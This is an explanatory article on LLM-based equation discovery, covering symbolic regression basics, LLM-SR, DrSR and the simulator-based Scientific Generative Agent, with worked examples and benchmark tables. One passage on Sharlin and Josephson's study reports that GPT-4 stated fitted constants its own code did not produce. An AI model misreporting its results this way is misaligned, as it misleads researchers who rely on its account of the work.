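# Equation discovery with large language models: how candidate laws are proposed, fitted and tested

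## What is equation discovery, and what can a language model add?

Equation discovery, or symbolic regression, is the search for a formula that describes a set of measurements without fixing the formula's form beforehand. Ordinary regression starts from a chosen form, such as a straight line, and computes only the numbers in it. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, and it produces an explicit formula that a scientist can read and compare with existing theory (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*). Scientists searched for such formulas by hand for centuries, and computer programs have done so since the 1970s. In the last few years, research groups have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of the work.

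Equation discovery starts from a table in which each row holds measured inputs x and a measured output y. The aim is to find a short formula f such that f(x) is close to y, both for the rows in the table and for rows not used in the search.

### The form and the constants

The planets give a small example. Let a be a planet's average distance from the Sun, with Earth's distance as the unit, and let T be the time of one orbit in years. Suppose the table holds only Earth, Jupiter and Saturn. One candidate formula is

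T = c·a^p

where c and p are still blank. A formula in this state, with its form fixed and its constants open, is a *skeleton*. *Constant fitting* then fills the blanks with the numbers that bring the predictions as close as possible to the measurements. Here it is easy. Taking logarithms turns the skeleton into a straight line, log T = log c + p·log a, and the best line through the three planets has c = 1.00 and p = 1.50. This is Kepler's third law, which Johannes Kepler published in 1619: the square of the period grows as the cube of the distance.

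Most skeletons can't be made linear in this way, so a numerical optimiser starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the constants until the error stops falling. It can get stuck on a poor answer, so in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) restarted their optimiser up to 30 times from random positions for each formula.

A second candidate is a quadratic, T = c₀ + c₁·a + c₂·a². Fitting it gives T = −0.685 + 1.512a + 0.173a², which passes exactly through all three planets, whereas the power law misses Jupiter very slightly. This closer fit is only weak evidence for the quadratic, because its three constants let it match any three planets, whatever their periods.

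| Planet | Distance a | True period T | Power law | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (fitted) | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter (fitted) | 5.203 | 11.86 | 11.86 | 11.86 |
| Saturn (fitted) | 9.537 | 29.45 | 29.45 | 29.45 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| Uranus | 19.19 | 84.0 | 84 | 92 |
| Neptune | 30.07 | 164.8 | 165 | 201 |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.07 |

### Testing on new data

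Mars lies between Earth and Jupiter, so predicting its period is an *in-range* test: the planet is new but its distance falls inside the span of the fitted data. The quadratic is about 7% off. Neptune lies three times as far out as Saturn, which makes it an *out-of-range* test, and there the quadratic overshoots by 36 years. At the other end it gives Mercury a year of negative length. (Papers usually call the two kinds of test ID and OOD, for in-domain and out-of-domain.)

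To compare formulas across problems with different units, researchers use the *normalised mean squared error*, or NMSE. In the form that Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give in *LLM-SRBench*, a benchmark for this field,

NMSE = Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is a true value in the test set, ŷᵢ the prediction for it and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect formula scores 0. A formula that does no better than predicting the average every time scores 1, and a worse one scores above 1. On Uranus and Neptune together the quadratic has an NMSE of 0.42 and the power law has one below 0.00001. Squaring gives large values most of the weight: adding Mercury to the test set would hardly move the sum of the quadratic's squared errors, although a negative year is the most absurd number in the table.

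### Why data never single out one formula

The power law passes all of these tests, but other formulas would too. One is the power law plus the term k·(a − 1)(a − 5.203)(a − 9.537). This term is zero at Earth, Jupiter and Saturn, so for any k the new formula fits those three planets exactly as well as the power law does. With k = 0.001, the prediction for Mars changes by less than six days, and the prediction for Neptune changes by about 15 years. Measuring Neptune's period would rule out this value of k, but multiplying the term by (a − 30.07) would make it zero at Neptune too, and the same can be done for every planet added.

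Desmond (2025) notes in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that a polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass through any N points. Similarly, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* that different equations of motion can produce indistinguishable motions over a limited time, especially when the measurements are noisy.

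This happens with real data and established laws. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira fitted formulas for the expansion rate of the universe to two astronomical datasets and ranked them by a measure that penalizes both error and length. About 40 of them ranked above the Friedmann equation, the standard account of that expansion. They concluded only that the equation cannot be singled out from these particular data, not that it is wrong.

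Choosing a formula therefore requires a criterion besides fit, usually brevity. If we count every variable, constant and operation as one symbol, the power law has five symbols (c, a, p, a multiplication and a power). The quadratic has nine when written as c₀ + a·(c₁ + c₂·a). The nuisance formula with k is even longer.

Even short formulas are hard to find, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. An alphabet of s symbols gives sⁿ strings of length n. Bartlett and colleagues counted the formulas of up to ten symbols that can be built from one input variable, one kind of adjustable constant and six operations. The naive estimate is about 168 million strings. Some 5.2 million of these are valid formulas, and 134,234 remain after merging equivalent ones. Desmond estimates that a full search at this length takes around 200 processor-hours, and expects that even vastly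 more computing power would extend it by only about one symbol. In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved that the general problem belongs to a class for which no known method is efficient in every case.

### How the older programs search

A practical program therefore looks at a small part of the space, and the older methods differ mainly in how they choose that part.

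Pat Langley began BACON in the 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon and others. The program used rules of thumb to search for ratios, products and differences of the measured columns that stay constant, as King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Given the planets' orbital periods T and mean distances from the Sun a, it might find that T/a rises from 1.00 for Earth to 2.28 for Jupiter and 3.09 for Saturn, while T/a² falls from 1.00 to 0.44 and 0.32. Because one rises as the other falls, it would multiply them and find that T²/a³ is 1.00 for all three planets, which is Kepler's third law. King thinks that BACON mattered less for the laws it recovered, which were already known, than for showing that a machine could carry out part of scientific discovery as a series of explicit steps. The data were idealised, though, and combinations of real measurements are seldom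 so constant.

*Genetic programming* drops the fixed rules and works by trial and selection. A widely used version is PySR, which Cranmer (2023) describes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. PySR stores each formula as a tree. The tree for the power law has a multiplication at the top, with c on one branch and a power on the other, and a and p below the power. The program begins with populations of small random formulas. It repeatedly draws a handful from a population, usually picks the one with the best score, and randomly changes a copy of it, for instance by turning a plus into a times. If the altered copy is accepted, it replaces the oldest formula in the population. Occasionally, two formulas swap branches instead. PySR also periodically simplifies the algebra and uses an optimiser to adjust the constants. It returns the most accurate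 formula found at each length, and the user chooses among them.

Cranmer tested PySR and five other programs on nine historical laws, using the original measurements where they were easy to get. Each program had five runs of up to an hour per law. PySR found Kepler's third law in all five runs, and DSR found it in four. The other four programs never found it, although Operon came within a constant factor every time. No program recovered Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines.

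Cranmer wrote PySR, and researchers with methods of their own to promote have reported less favorable results for it. Desmond gave six programs 100,000 noise-free points from the normal distribution's bell curve. His exhaustive search found the formula in a seven-symbol form and Operon found a longer version, but PySR and the other three returned only approximations. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, generated noisy points from a straight line and found that PySR, on its default settings, produced badly overcomplicated curves when the noise was high. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Call for Action*. They tested 25 methods on 24 datasets, including Kepler's own table of six planets, and found that no method was best in every case.

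SINDy, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced in *Discovering governing equations from data*, avoids the open-ended search. For a system that changes over time, the user supplies a *dictionary* of candidate terms, such as x, x², xy and sin x, and SINDy looks for a weighted sum of a few of them that matches the measured rate of change. It first fits weights to all the terms by least squares, then sets every weight below a cutoff to zero, refits the remaining terms and repeats until the list of terms stops changing. This is fast, and the cutoff keeps the equation short. However, the right term must be in the dictionary, a limit that Lou and colleagues stress. The same kind of regression on our planets, with a dictionary of 1, a, a² and a³, could never return Kepler's law, because a^1.5 is not on the list. It would return a polynomial instead, which might fit quite well.

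The program in *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) uses properties common in physical formulas. Units have to match on both sides, many quantities matter only through their difference or ratio, and many formulas split into factors that share no variables. For Newton's law of gravitation, the program started with nine input columns: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Matching the units reduced these to six. The program then used a neural network trained on the data to estimate the unknown function at points that had not been measured. These estimates showed that two pairs of the remaining columns mattered only as differences, which left four columns, and that the function was a product of two simpler ones. Polynomial fitting solved both. The program found all 100 equations in a set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while the best earlier software found 71.

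That set is easier than real research, however. As Cranmer observes, it includes the physical constants among the inputs, while the original discoverers had to find them along with the equation. The method also relies on people to prepare the data. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), which applied the method to the Moon's orbit, reports that choosing the coordinate system still requires an expert.

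### What a language model could add

A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text and code to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The text a user gives it is the *prompt*. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This process is called *sampling*, and because it is random, the same prompt can produce a different formula each time. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often unlikely fragments are drawn.

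The first potential gain from using an LLM is that the prompt can include what the variables mean, in plain words. A standard PySR run works on the numbers alone, so renaming a and T as x₁ and y changes nothing. AI Feynman uses the variables' units but nothing else about their meaning. The LLM prompt in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), by contrast, contains a short description of the problem, definitions of the variables and a few simple sample formulas. If the prompt defines T as an orbital period and a as a distance from the Sun, a model that has learned from physics texts is far more likely to propose a power of a than a cosine of a. The search then starts among the plausible formulas out of the millions of valid ones.

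LLMs can also write a skeleton as a short program, such as `def period(a, params): return params[0] * a**params[1]`, where the entries of `params` are the blanks. Programs can name intermediate quantities and switch from one rule to another at a threshold, as many empirical laws do. PySR can express such a switch too, but the user has to think of it and define the operator first.

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas with *LLM-SR*, a system in which an LLM proposes skeletons and an optimiser fits them. One test problem was the simulated growth of *E. coli* bacteria, with unfamiliar terms for temperature and acidity in place of the textbook ones. PySR reached an NMSE of 0.038 within the range of the fitted data and 1.01 outside it, where it did no better than predicting the average. LLM-SR, using the open model Mixtral, reached 0.0026 and 0.0037. The usual growth models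 multiply separate factors for population, food, temperature and acidity. An LLM can pick up this kind of structure from the literature, while PySR has to find it from scratch.

A further experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. When the team removed the verbal description from the prompt for an oscillator problem, the results became considerably worse. Restricting the model to one-line formulas also made them worse, but by less. The experiment covered only one problem and used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so it supports the idea but doesn't show how large the effect is for other problems or models.

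The knowledge that helps an LLM search for equations can also let it skip the search. Kepler's third law is in physics textbooks, so an LLM that receives the planet table with its column names can write T = a^1.5 without using any of the rows.

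## How does a language model propose an equation and have it fitted to data?

LLM-SR works in rounds. In each round, an LLM proposes equation skeletons, an optimiser fits their constants, and the best attempts go into the next prompt as examples. Most later systems divide the work the same way. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), for instance, also leaves the constants to an optimiser, and *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* used the same scheme with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

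### The prompt and the skeleton

Shojaee and colleagues' prompt has four parts: an instruction to complete a function with the physical meaning of its inputs in mind, a short description of the problem and its variables, the Python code that will fit and score the answer, and one or more earlier skeletons. It ends with the header of a new function, labelled as an improved version of the last one, and the LLM writes the body. The prompt contains none of the measurements.

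The first round has no earlier attempts to use as examples, so the example is a linear formula. For the bacteria problem it is `params[0]*B + params[1]*S + params[2]*T + params[3]*pH + params[4]`, where B is the population density, S the concentration of food and T the temperature. The LLM writes four new skeletons per prompt, each with up to ten constants, at a sampling temperature of 0.8. The software runs the skeletons and discards any that crash, take more than 30 seconds or need more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

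### Fitting and scoring

LLM-SR fits the constants with either BFGS or Adam. BFGS estimates how the error surface curves from its slope at successive points, then uses that estimate to choose a direction in which to search for a lower point. Adam takes thousands of small downhill steps. It suits larger problems, but needs skeletons written for PyTorch, a library that computes the slopes automatically. BFGS did slightly better in the team's tests, probably because the LLM wrote better code for NumPy, the library used with BFGS, than for PyTorch.

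The score of a fitted skeleton is the negative mean squared error,

s = −(1/n) Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

so a perfect equation scores 0 and worse ones score lower. The score has no penalty for length.

### Two rounds on an oscillator

One of the test problems, Oscillation 2, is a damped oscillator, something like a mass on an odd spring that an outside force pushes back and forth. The task is to find its acceleration from its position x, its velocity v and the time t. The true equation is

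acceleration = 0.3 sin t − 0.5v³ − xv − 5x·exp(0.5x)

The benchmark data come from a simulated motion, but this example uses a small grid because it is easier to check by hand. On the grid, x and v each take the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, while t takes 0, π/2, π and 3π/2. The acceleration is computed for all 100 combinations.

In the first round, the skeleton is p₀x + p₁v + p₂t + p₃. The best constants give −5.54x − 0.425v − 0.076t − 1.115, with a mean squared error of 1.51, so the score is −1.51. The NMSE is 0.089, which is already a fair fit because the spring's pull dominates the motion and is roughly proportional to x.

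An LLM that reads "damped oscillator" in the description will tend to think in forces, and the programs that LLM-SR produced for these problems did combine a driving, a damping and a restoring force. A plausible second skeleton is:

```
driving   = params[0] * np.sin(params[1] * t)
damping   = params[2] * v**3
restoring = params[3] * x + params[4] * x**2
return driving + damping + restoring
```

The optimiser now finds 0.3 sin t − 0.5v³ − 5.54x − 2.60x². The error falls to 0.27 and the NMSE to 0.016. The sin t and v³ terms are exactly right, the x and x² terms together approximate the restoring force well, and the xv term is missing.

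In the real run, GPT-3.5 also found the sine early and the harder terms later. The final equation had all the correct terms except −5x·exp(0.5x), in place of which it had 5(1 − exp(x)). The two terms are almost equal for small x, since both Taylor series begin −5x − 2.5x². At x = 1 they give −8.24 and −8.59, and at x = 2 they give −27.2 and −31.9. Despite the wrong term, the equation had a nearly perfect in-range NMSE of about 0.0000002.

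### The memory of earlier candidates

LLM-SR keeps ten separate populations of skeletons, called *islands*, because if every prompt showed the best skeleton so far, the search would soon produce only variations on it. Each prompt takes its examples, usually two, from one randomly chosen island, and a new skeleton enters that island only if it beats the island's best score. An early success on one island therefore doesn't affect the other nine at first. Every four hours, the software empties the five worst islands and restarts each with the best skeleton from one of the other five.

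Within an island, LLM-SR groups programs with the same score into clusters and picks a cluster by *Boltzmann sampling*:

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Here Pᵢ is the probability of picking cluster i, sᵢ is its score, and τ is a second temperature, separate from the LLM's, that sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. It follows the schedule

τ = 0.1 × (1 − (u mod 10,000)/10,000)

where u is the number of programs on the island. As an island fills up, τ falls and the draw becomes stricter. In practice an island that admits only improvements will hold far fewer than 10,000 programs, so τ should stay near 0.1.

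At that value, the second oscillator skeleton (score −0.27) is over 200,000 times as likely as the linear one (−1.51) to be chosen as an example. These odds depend on the units because the score is a raw error, not an NMSE. Recording the acceleration in a unit twice as large would quarter both errors and cut the odds to about 22 to one.

The last step picks a program from the chosen cluster, with a preference for short ones:

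P(f) ∝ exp(−ℓ)

where ℓ is the program's length in characters, rescaled so that the shortest program in the cluster has 0 and the longest has 1. The shortest is then 2.7 times as likely as the longest. This is a mild preference, and it applies only between programs with equal scores, which should be rare if each newcomer has to beat the island's best. The limit of ten constants probably does more to keep the equations short.

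### Test problems and results

Shojaee and colleagues built new test problems because LLM-SR solved the standard Feynman equations so quickly that they suspected the language model had memorised them. Oscillation 1 and Oscillation 2 are invented equations that combine familiar kinds of force in unfamiliar ways. The *E. coli* problem combines the textbook term for food, S/(K + S), with unfamiliar terms. The fourth problem uses real measurements from stretching an aluminium alloy at six temperatures between 20°C and 300°C. The task is to predict the stress in the metal from its temperature and strain (how far it has stretched), for which no accepted formula exists.

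The comparison covered six other programs. GPlearn and PySR use genetic programming. DSR trains a neural network on each new dataset to propose better and better formulas, and uDSR adds genetic programming to it. NeSymReS and E2E are networks trained beforehand on millions of artificial datasets and their equations. The search programs ran for over two million iterations, and the team reported the best of five runs for each of the six. LLM-SR ran for about 2,500 iterations, which produced about 10,000 skeletons. Each cell below gives the in-range NMSE, then the out-of-range NMSE.

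| Program | Oscillation 1 | Oscillation 2 | *E. coli* growth | Stress in aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPlearn | 0.016 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 3.19 | 1.08 / 1.04 | 0.11 / 0.41 |
| NeSymReS | 0.0047 / 0.54 | 0.25 / 0.65 | too many inputs | 0.79 / 0.64 |
| E2E | 0.0082 / 0.37 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.63 / 1.45 | 0.23 / 0.59 |
| DSR | 0.0087 / 0.25 | 0.058 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 2.43 | 0.33 / 1.11 |
| uDSR | 0.0003 / 0.0007 | 0.0032 / 0.0015 | 0.33 / 5.46 | 0.050 / 0.18 |
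| PySR | 0.0009 / 0.31 | 0.0002 / 0.0098 | 0.038 / 1.01 | 0.033 / 0.13 |
| LLM-SR, Mixtral | 0.00000008 / 0.0002 | 0.0030 / 0.029 | 0.0026 / 0.0037 | 0.016 / 0.095 |
| LLM-SR, GPT-3.5 | 0.0000005 / 0.0005 | 0.0000002 / 0.00004 | 0.021 / 0.026 | 0.021 / 0.052 |

LLM-SR has the lowest error in every column, but it does not always beat the other programs with both language models. On Oscillation 2, the Mixtral version did worse than PySR both inside and outside the fitted range. On Oscillation 1, uDSR came close to LLM-SR outside that range. LLM-SR's advantage is clearest on the bacteria problem, where every other program did worse outside the fitted range than predicting the average would have.

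"Out of range" also means different things in different columns. For the oscillators, it means the first 20 time units of a motion whose later part supplied the training data. For the aluminium, it means the test at 200°C, which lies between temperatures in the training data. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), a library of tools for AI agents that includes a version of LLM-SR, points out that the aluminium test is therefore one of interpolation. Its own eight-constant equation reached an NMSE of 0.074 at 200°C, against 0.68 for a cubic polynomial, so the test can still distinguish a sensible form from a generic one.

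Reruns of LLM-SR by other groups give different numbers. *DrSR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an LLM-SR error of 0.23 on the bacteria problem with the same Mixtral model, nearly 90 times the original in-range figure. On Oscillation 2, the rerun's error was about 65 times lower than the original. The search is random and the test settings may have differed, so a severalfold difference in error between two systems on one problem is weak evidence that one is better.

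### What each part contributes

To see which parts matter, Shojaee and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran Oscillation 2 with GPT-3.5.

| Version of LLM-SR | In-range NMSE | Out-of-range NMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0000002 | 0.00004 |
| One island, always showing the top-scoring examples | 0.000006 | 0.0008 |
| One-line formulas instead of programs | 0.00003 | 0.0043 |
| No description of the problem or variables | 0.00005 | 0.0071 |
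| No repeated refinement | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| LLM writes the constants itself, no optimiser | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The optimiser matters most. Without it, the LLM has to guess every number and does worse than most of the older programs. Refinement is second, although later studies found that repeated revision adds little over drawing fresh candidates. The verbal description matters much less here, since removing it makes the in-range error about 200 times larger but still lower than PySR's.

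The team also removed the description and the program format on the other three problems. Both removals made the results worse on all three, and removing the description hurt most on the bacteria problem, where the model could draw on a standard structure from the literature. Switching to a stronger model, GPT-4o, cut the out-of-range error on Oscillation 2 from 0.00004 to about 0.000001.

### Showing the model the data

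LLM-SR gives the LLM information about the data only indirectly, through the skeletons that have survived. *In-Context Symbolic Regression* (Merler, Haitsiukevich and colleagues, 2024) instead includes up to 40 of the data points in the prompt, along with the five best formulas so far and their errors, but leaves out what the variables mean. The LLM proposes a set of starting formulas, then tries to improve on them for up to 50 rounds, with five new formulas per round. Unlike LLM-SR, the method does not divide the formulas into islands. A least-squares routine fits the constants of each formula from five random starting points.

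They did put length into the score:

r = 1/(1 + NMSE) + 0.05·exp(−C/30)

where C is the number of symbols in the formula. (Their NMSE divides by the sum of the squared y values, not by the variance.) The first term rewards fit and the second rewards brevity. Cutting a formula from 20 symbols to 10 adds about 0.01 to the score, as much as removing an NMSE of 0.01 would. Without the second term, the formulas grew from an average of about 7 symbols to about 18.

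With the small model Llama 3 8B, the method had an average R² of 0.993 on four standard sets of formulas in one or two variables, matching uDSR, the best of six other programs. R² is 1 minus the NMSE as defined earlier. The LLM's formulas were shorter, averaging 6.7 symbols compared with 20 for uDSR's.

But these sets are easy. Merler and colleagues also asked the LLM for random formulas without showing it any data, fitted their constants and kept the best. This reached an R² of 0.96 on one set, against 0.996 for the full method, and 0.77 against 0.98 on the hardest set. So the LLM does use the data, but on simple problems, fitting a few hundred common formulas with a good optimiser does nearly as well.

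Sharlin and Josephson (2024), in *In Context Learning and Reasoning for Symbolic Regression with Large Language Models*, ran a similar loop on real chemistry data with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 wrote correct curve-fitting code but reported constants that the code didn't produce, so they moved the fitting to an outside program. When they put sample formulas in the prompt to show the format, GPT-4 returned those formulas as answers. It also proposed both x + c and x − c, which are equivalent once c is fitted. Results improved when the model wrote down its observations before proposing formulas. The loop recovered two known laws for how gases stick to surfaces, but it did not outperform established programs on harder targets.

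Raw data points take up a lot of space in a prompt. Merler's team found that with more than about 40 points, the LLM often just continued the list of numbers. DrSR, which builds on LLM-SR, has the LLM turn the data into short written observations first. The LLM reads 100 sampled rows and notes patterns such as which inputs make the output rise and which seem to act together. Whenever a new best equation appears, the LLM reads 100 rows again, this time with the *residuals*, the differences between the measured and predicted values, and updates its notes.

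DrSR also keeps a list of lessons. After DrSR scores each candidate, the LLM writes down why the candidate did better or worse than the current best, or why it failed to run. DrSR then includes some of the recent lessons in the next prompt. Lessons about failed runs are useful because many proposals don't run. On the bacteria and aluminium problems, fewer than 30% of LLM-SR's proposals ran, compared with 40% to 60% of DrSR's.

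With Mixtral, DrSR reduced the error from 0.23 to 0.020 on the bacteria problem and from 0.053 to 0.016 on the aluminium problem, relative to the team's own reruns of LLM-SR. Its error on Oscillation 2 was practically zero, but it did slightly worse than LLM-SR on two rearranged textbook equations. Wang and colleagues stress that DrSR needed only 1,000 iterations, against 2,000 for LLM-SR. However, DrSR also calls the LLM again to draw a lesson from every candidate, so halving the iterations doesn't halve the computation.

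### Good skeletons with badly fitted constants

All these systems perform *bilevel optimisation*, in which an outer search looks for skeletons and an inner search fits the constants of each one. The outer search uses only the score that the inner search returns. If the inner search fails to find good constants, a correct skeleton gets a bad score and the system discards it.

Constants inside sines, powers and exponentials are usually the hardest to fit. Suppose the data follow sin t from t = 20 to t = 50, and the skeleton is a·sin(bt + c). The error has a deep valley around the true frequency, b = 1, but the valley only extends from about 0.8 to 1.2. Beyond it are shallower valleys, and an optimiser that starts at b = 1.3 will usually stay near there, with about 95% of the error left. The Adam version of LLM-SR starts every constant at 1.0, which happens to be the true frequency in Oscillation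 2 but won't always be close to the true value in other problems.

*When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The team, which includes several of DrSR's developers, ran LLM-SR on 129 synthetic problems with a small open model, then refitted the discarded skeletons with a better optimiser. On average, 22% of the discarded skeletons then fit better than the equation the system had preferred at the time. The share was 48% for materials science problems and 6% for physics problems.

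In a second test, the team took 200 promising skeletons and counted a miss whenever an optimiser's error was more than three times the lowest error from any of four methods. BFGS missed on 70% of the skeletons with a single starting point and 54.5% with several, while the new optimiser missed on 9.5%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since the team chose some of the skeletons because refitting had improved them.

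The new optimiser, SAGE-Fit, reduces the number of unknowns it has to search over. In a·sin(bx + c) + d, for example, linear regression gives the best a and d once b and c are fixed, so the search has two unknowns instead of four. Starting points that look far apart can also produce the same curve, as with sin x and sin(x + 2π), so SAGE-Fit tries 100 starting points and refines the eight whose curves differ most from one another.

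Using this fitting method in LLM-SR, with nothing else changed, raised numeric accuracy in chemistry from 33% to 61% at a tolerance of 10%. Symbolic accuracy, the share of problems where the equation has the right form, rose from 8% to 11% in chemistry and from 5% to 11% in physics. Even with much better fitting, the system got the form wrong on most problems. Poor fitting makes the system miss some good skeletons, but more often the LLM never proposes the right one.

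### One number for a whole equation

The second oscillator skeleton had an error of 0.27. About 93% of that comes from the missing xv term and the rest from the approximate restoring force. An LLM that sees only the score cannot tell which terms cause the error, so it might rewrite the damping term, which was already correct.

One remedy is to score each term separately. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026), the LLM proposes individual terms, and linear regression combines them into a weighted sum. A term's *influence* is how much the error on held-out data would rise if its weight were set to zero and the other weights stayed the same. The system keeps the six most influential terms, gives the LLM a list of those it kept and dropped, and prompts it for more.

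On the oscillator grid, the influence of x is about 15, that of v³ is 0.10 and that of the sine is only 0.045. These scores help identify useless terms, but the sine is part of the true law and would still be among the first terms removed if space ran short. The scores also cannot help identify terms that the equation does not yet include.

Residuals can show what an equation is missing. On the grid, subtracting the second equation's predictions from the true accelerations leaves a pattern that follows −xv almost exactly. *RISR* (2026) uses residuals this way to choose corrections. The share of problems it solved to within 1% rose from 8% with the LLM alone to 36% with a residual-informed search, and to 64% after a further round of residual-guided refinement. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a similar diagnostic add-on in *From Score to Diagnosis*, and it improved both LLM-based and genetic-programming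 systems.

*Deliberate Evolution* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM's proposals with and without a diagnostic tool. The true equation in the example is sin t + xt + x³, omitting constants, and the search had reached xt + x³, with a mean squared error of 0.44. When the tool showed that the residuals were correlated with sin t, the LLM added a sine term and the error fell to practically zero. Without the tool, the LLM started from the same equation but added x² instead. That term was wrong, but it lowered the error to 0.12, so a search guided by the score alone would have kept it and built on it.

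## What changes when a candidate law is tested inside a simulator?

The systems described so far fit an equation to measured values of the quantity it predicts. For the aluminium alloy, the data included measured stresses. But many laws predict a force or stress that nobody has measured, and the data show only the motion it causes. A film of a bouncing ball records where the ball's surface goes, not the stresses inside it. To test a candidate law on such data, a program can simulate the motion that the law implies and compare it with the recording.

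### Fitting a law through the motion it causes

Suppose a camera records a falling body, and the unknown is how air resistance depends on the speed v. Two candidates for the acceleration are

dv/dt = g − kv²  and  dv/dt = g − k′v

where g is 9.81 m/s². With k = 0.1 per metre, the quadratic law gives a final speed of 9.9 m/s, at which drag balances gravity. Setting k′ to 0.99 per second gives the linear law the same final speed. On the way there the two laws differ. One second after release, the body has a speed of 7.5 m/s under the quadratic law and 6.2 m/s under the linear one, and it has fallen 4.3 or 3.6 metres. Even a rough film of the fall can tell them apart, unless it starts after the body has reached its final speed, when both laws predict the same motion.

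Another option is to compute the acceleration from the recorded positions and then run an ordinary regression, but differentiation magnifies errors. If the camera takes 100 frames per second and each position has a random error of 1 mm, the computed accelerations have errors of about 24 m/s², more than twice g. A simulation computes positions from accelerations, so it doesn't need to differentiate the data.

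The constants still need fitting. A simulator advances the speed in small time steps Δt:

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + Δt·(g − kvₙ²)

Differentiating this rule with respect to k gives a matching rule for the sensitivity s = dv/dk:

sₙ₊₁ = (1 − 2kΔt·vₙ)·sₙ − Δt·vₙ²

A *differentiable simulator* computes such derivatives automatically. Suppose the recorded speed after one second is 7.5 m/s and the first guess is k = 0.05. The simulated speed is then 8.47 m/s, which is 0.97 m/s too high, and the sensitivity is about −22.4. Dividing 0.97 by 22.4 gives an increase in k of about 0.043, to 0.093. A second such step brings k very close to 0.1.

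### The Scientific Generative Agent

*LLM and Simulation as Bilevel Optimizers* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the Scientific Generative Agent (SGA), which combines an LLM with a differentiable simulator. The paper applies SGA to molecule design and to *constitutive laws*, the rules that give the stress in a material from its deformation. Rubber, sand and water behave differently because their constitutive laws differ. The equation of motion for a deformable body contains the stress, so it can't be solved without a constitutive law (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *VisionLaw*).

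SGA's search is a bilevel optimisation. In the notation of Ma and colleagues, the outer problem is

minimise L(y(E, Θ, θ̂; Φ)) over E and Θ, subject to G(E, Θ; Φ) ≤ 0

and the inner problem is

θ̂ ∈ argmin L(y(θ; Φ, E)) over θ in Θ

Here E is the form of the law, Θ specifies which constants are adjustable, and θ̂ holds their best values. Φ is the simulator, y is the motion it produces, and L is the loss, which measures the mismatch between y and the recorded motion. For the falling body, E could be g − kv², Θ would mark k as adjustable, and θ̂ would be 0.1. The validity constraint G ≤ 0 requires that the simulator be able to run the law, because even a mathematically sound formula can crash the simulation.

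The simulator represents a body as a cloud of particles. Each particle carries a 3×3 matrix F, the *deformation gradient*, which describes how the material around it has stretched and turned. An elastic law computes the stress from F. A plastic law replaces F with a corrected version to account for permanent deformation. The loss is the mean squared difference between the particles' simulated and target positions.

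SGA uses GPT-4 Turbo for the outer search. It ranks all previous laws by loss and puts the best five in the next prompt, together with feedback such as the fitted constants and how the loss fell during fitting. The LLM comments on each earlier law, writes a plan and then writes a new law as a short program. One function declares the constants and their starting values, and another computes the law.

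SGA samples 16 new laws in each round, four at a temperature of 0.5 and twelve at 1.0, for a total of 80 over five rounds. The laws sampled at 0.5 often repeat earlier ones with small changes, while those sampled at 1.0 vary more but also fail more often in the simulator. For each law, the inner search then runs the simulation repeatedly and uses its derivatives to adjust the law's constants with Adam.

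### Where the improvement comes from

Ma's team tested SGA on four tasks in which it had to infer a material's law from its motion. The search started from a linear elastic law in the first task and from a purely elastic one in the other three. The team compared SGA with four other ways of using an LLM, ranging from a single prompt with worked examples (chain of thought) to evolutionary searches such as FunSearch. The table gives the loss, where lower is better.

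| Method | (a) Nonlinear elastic | (b) Plastic, like metal | (c) Granular, like sand | (d) Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 298.5 | 1,462 | 150.0 | 384.1 |
| FunSearch | 210.3 | 872 | 82.8 | 139.5 |
| Eureka | 128.0 | 531 | 101.7 | 150.1 |
| OPRO | 136.2 | 508 | 99.2 | 128.8 |
| SGA without inner fitting | 90.2 | 517 | 83.6 | 68.4 |
| SGA without cautious samples | 0.0030 | 0.39 | 0.066 | practically 0 |
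| Complete SGA | 0.000052 | 0.21 | 0.060 | practically 0 |

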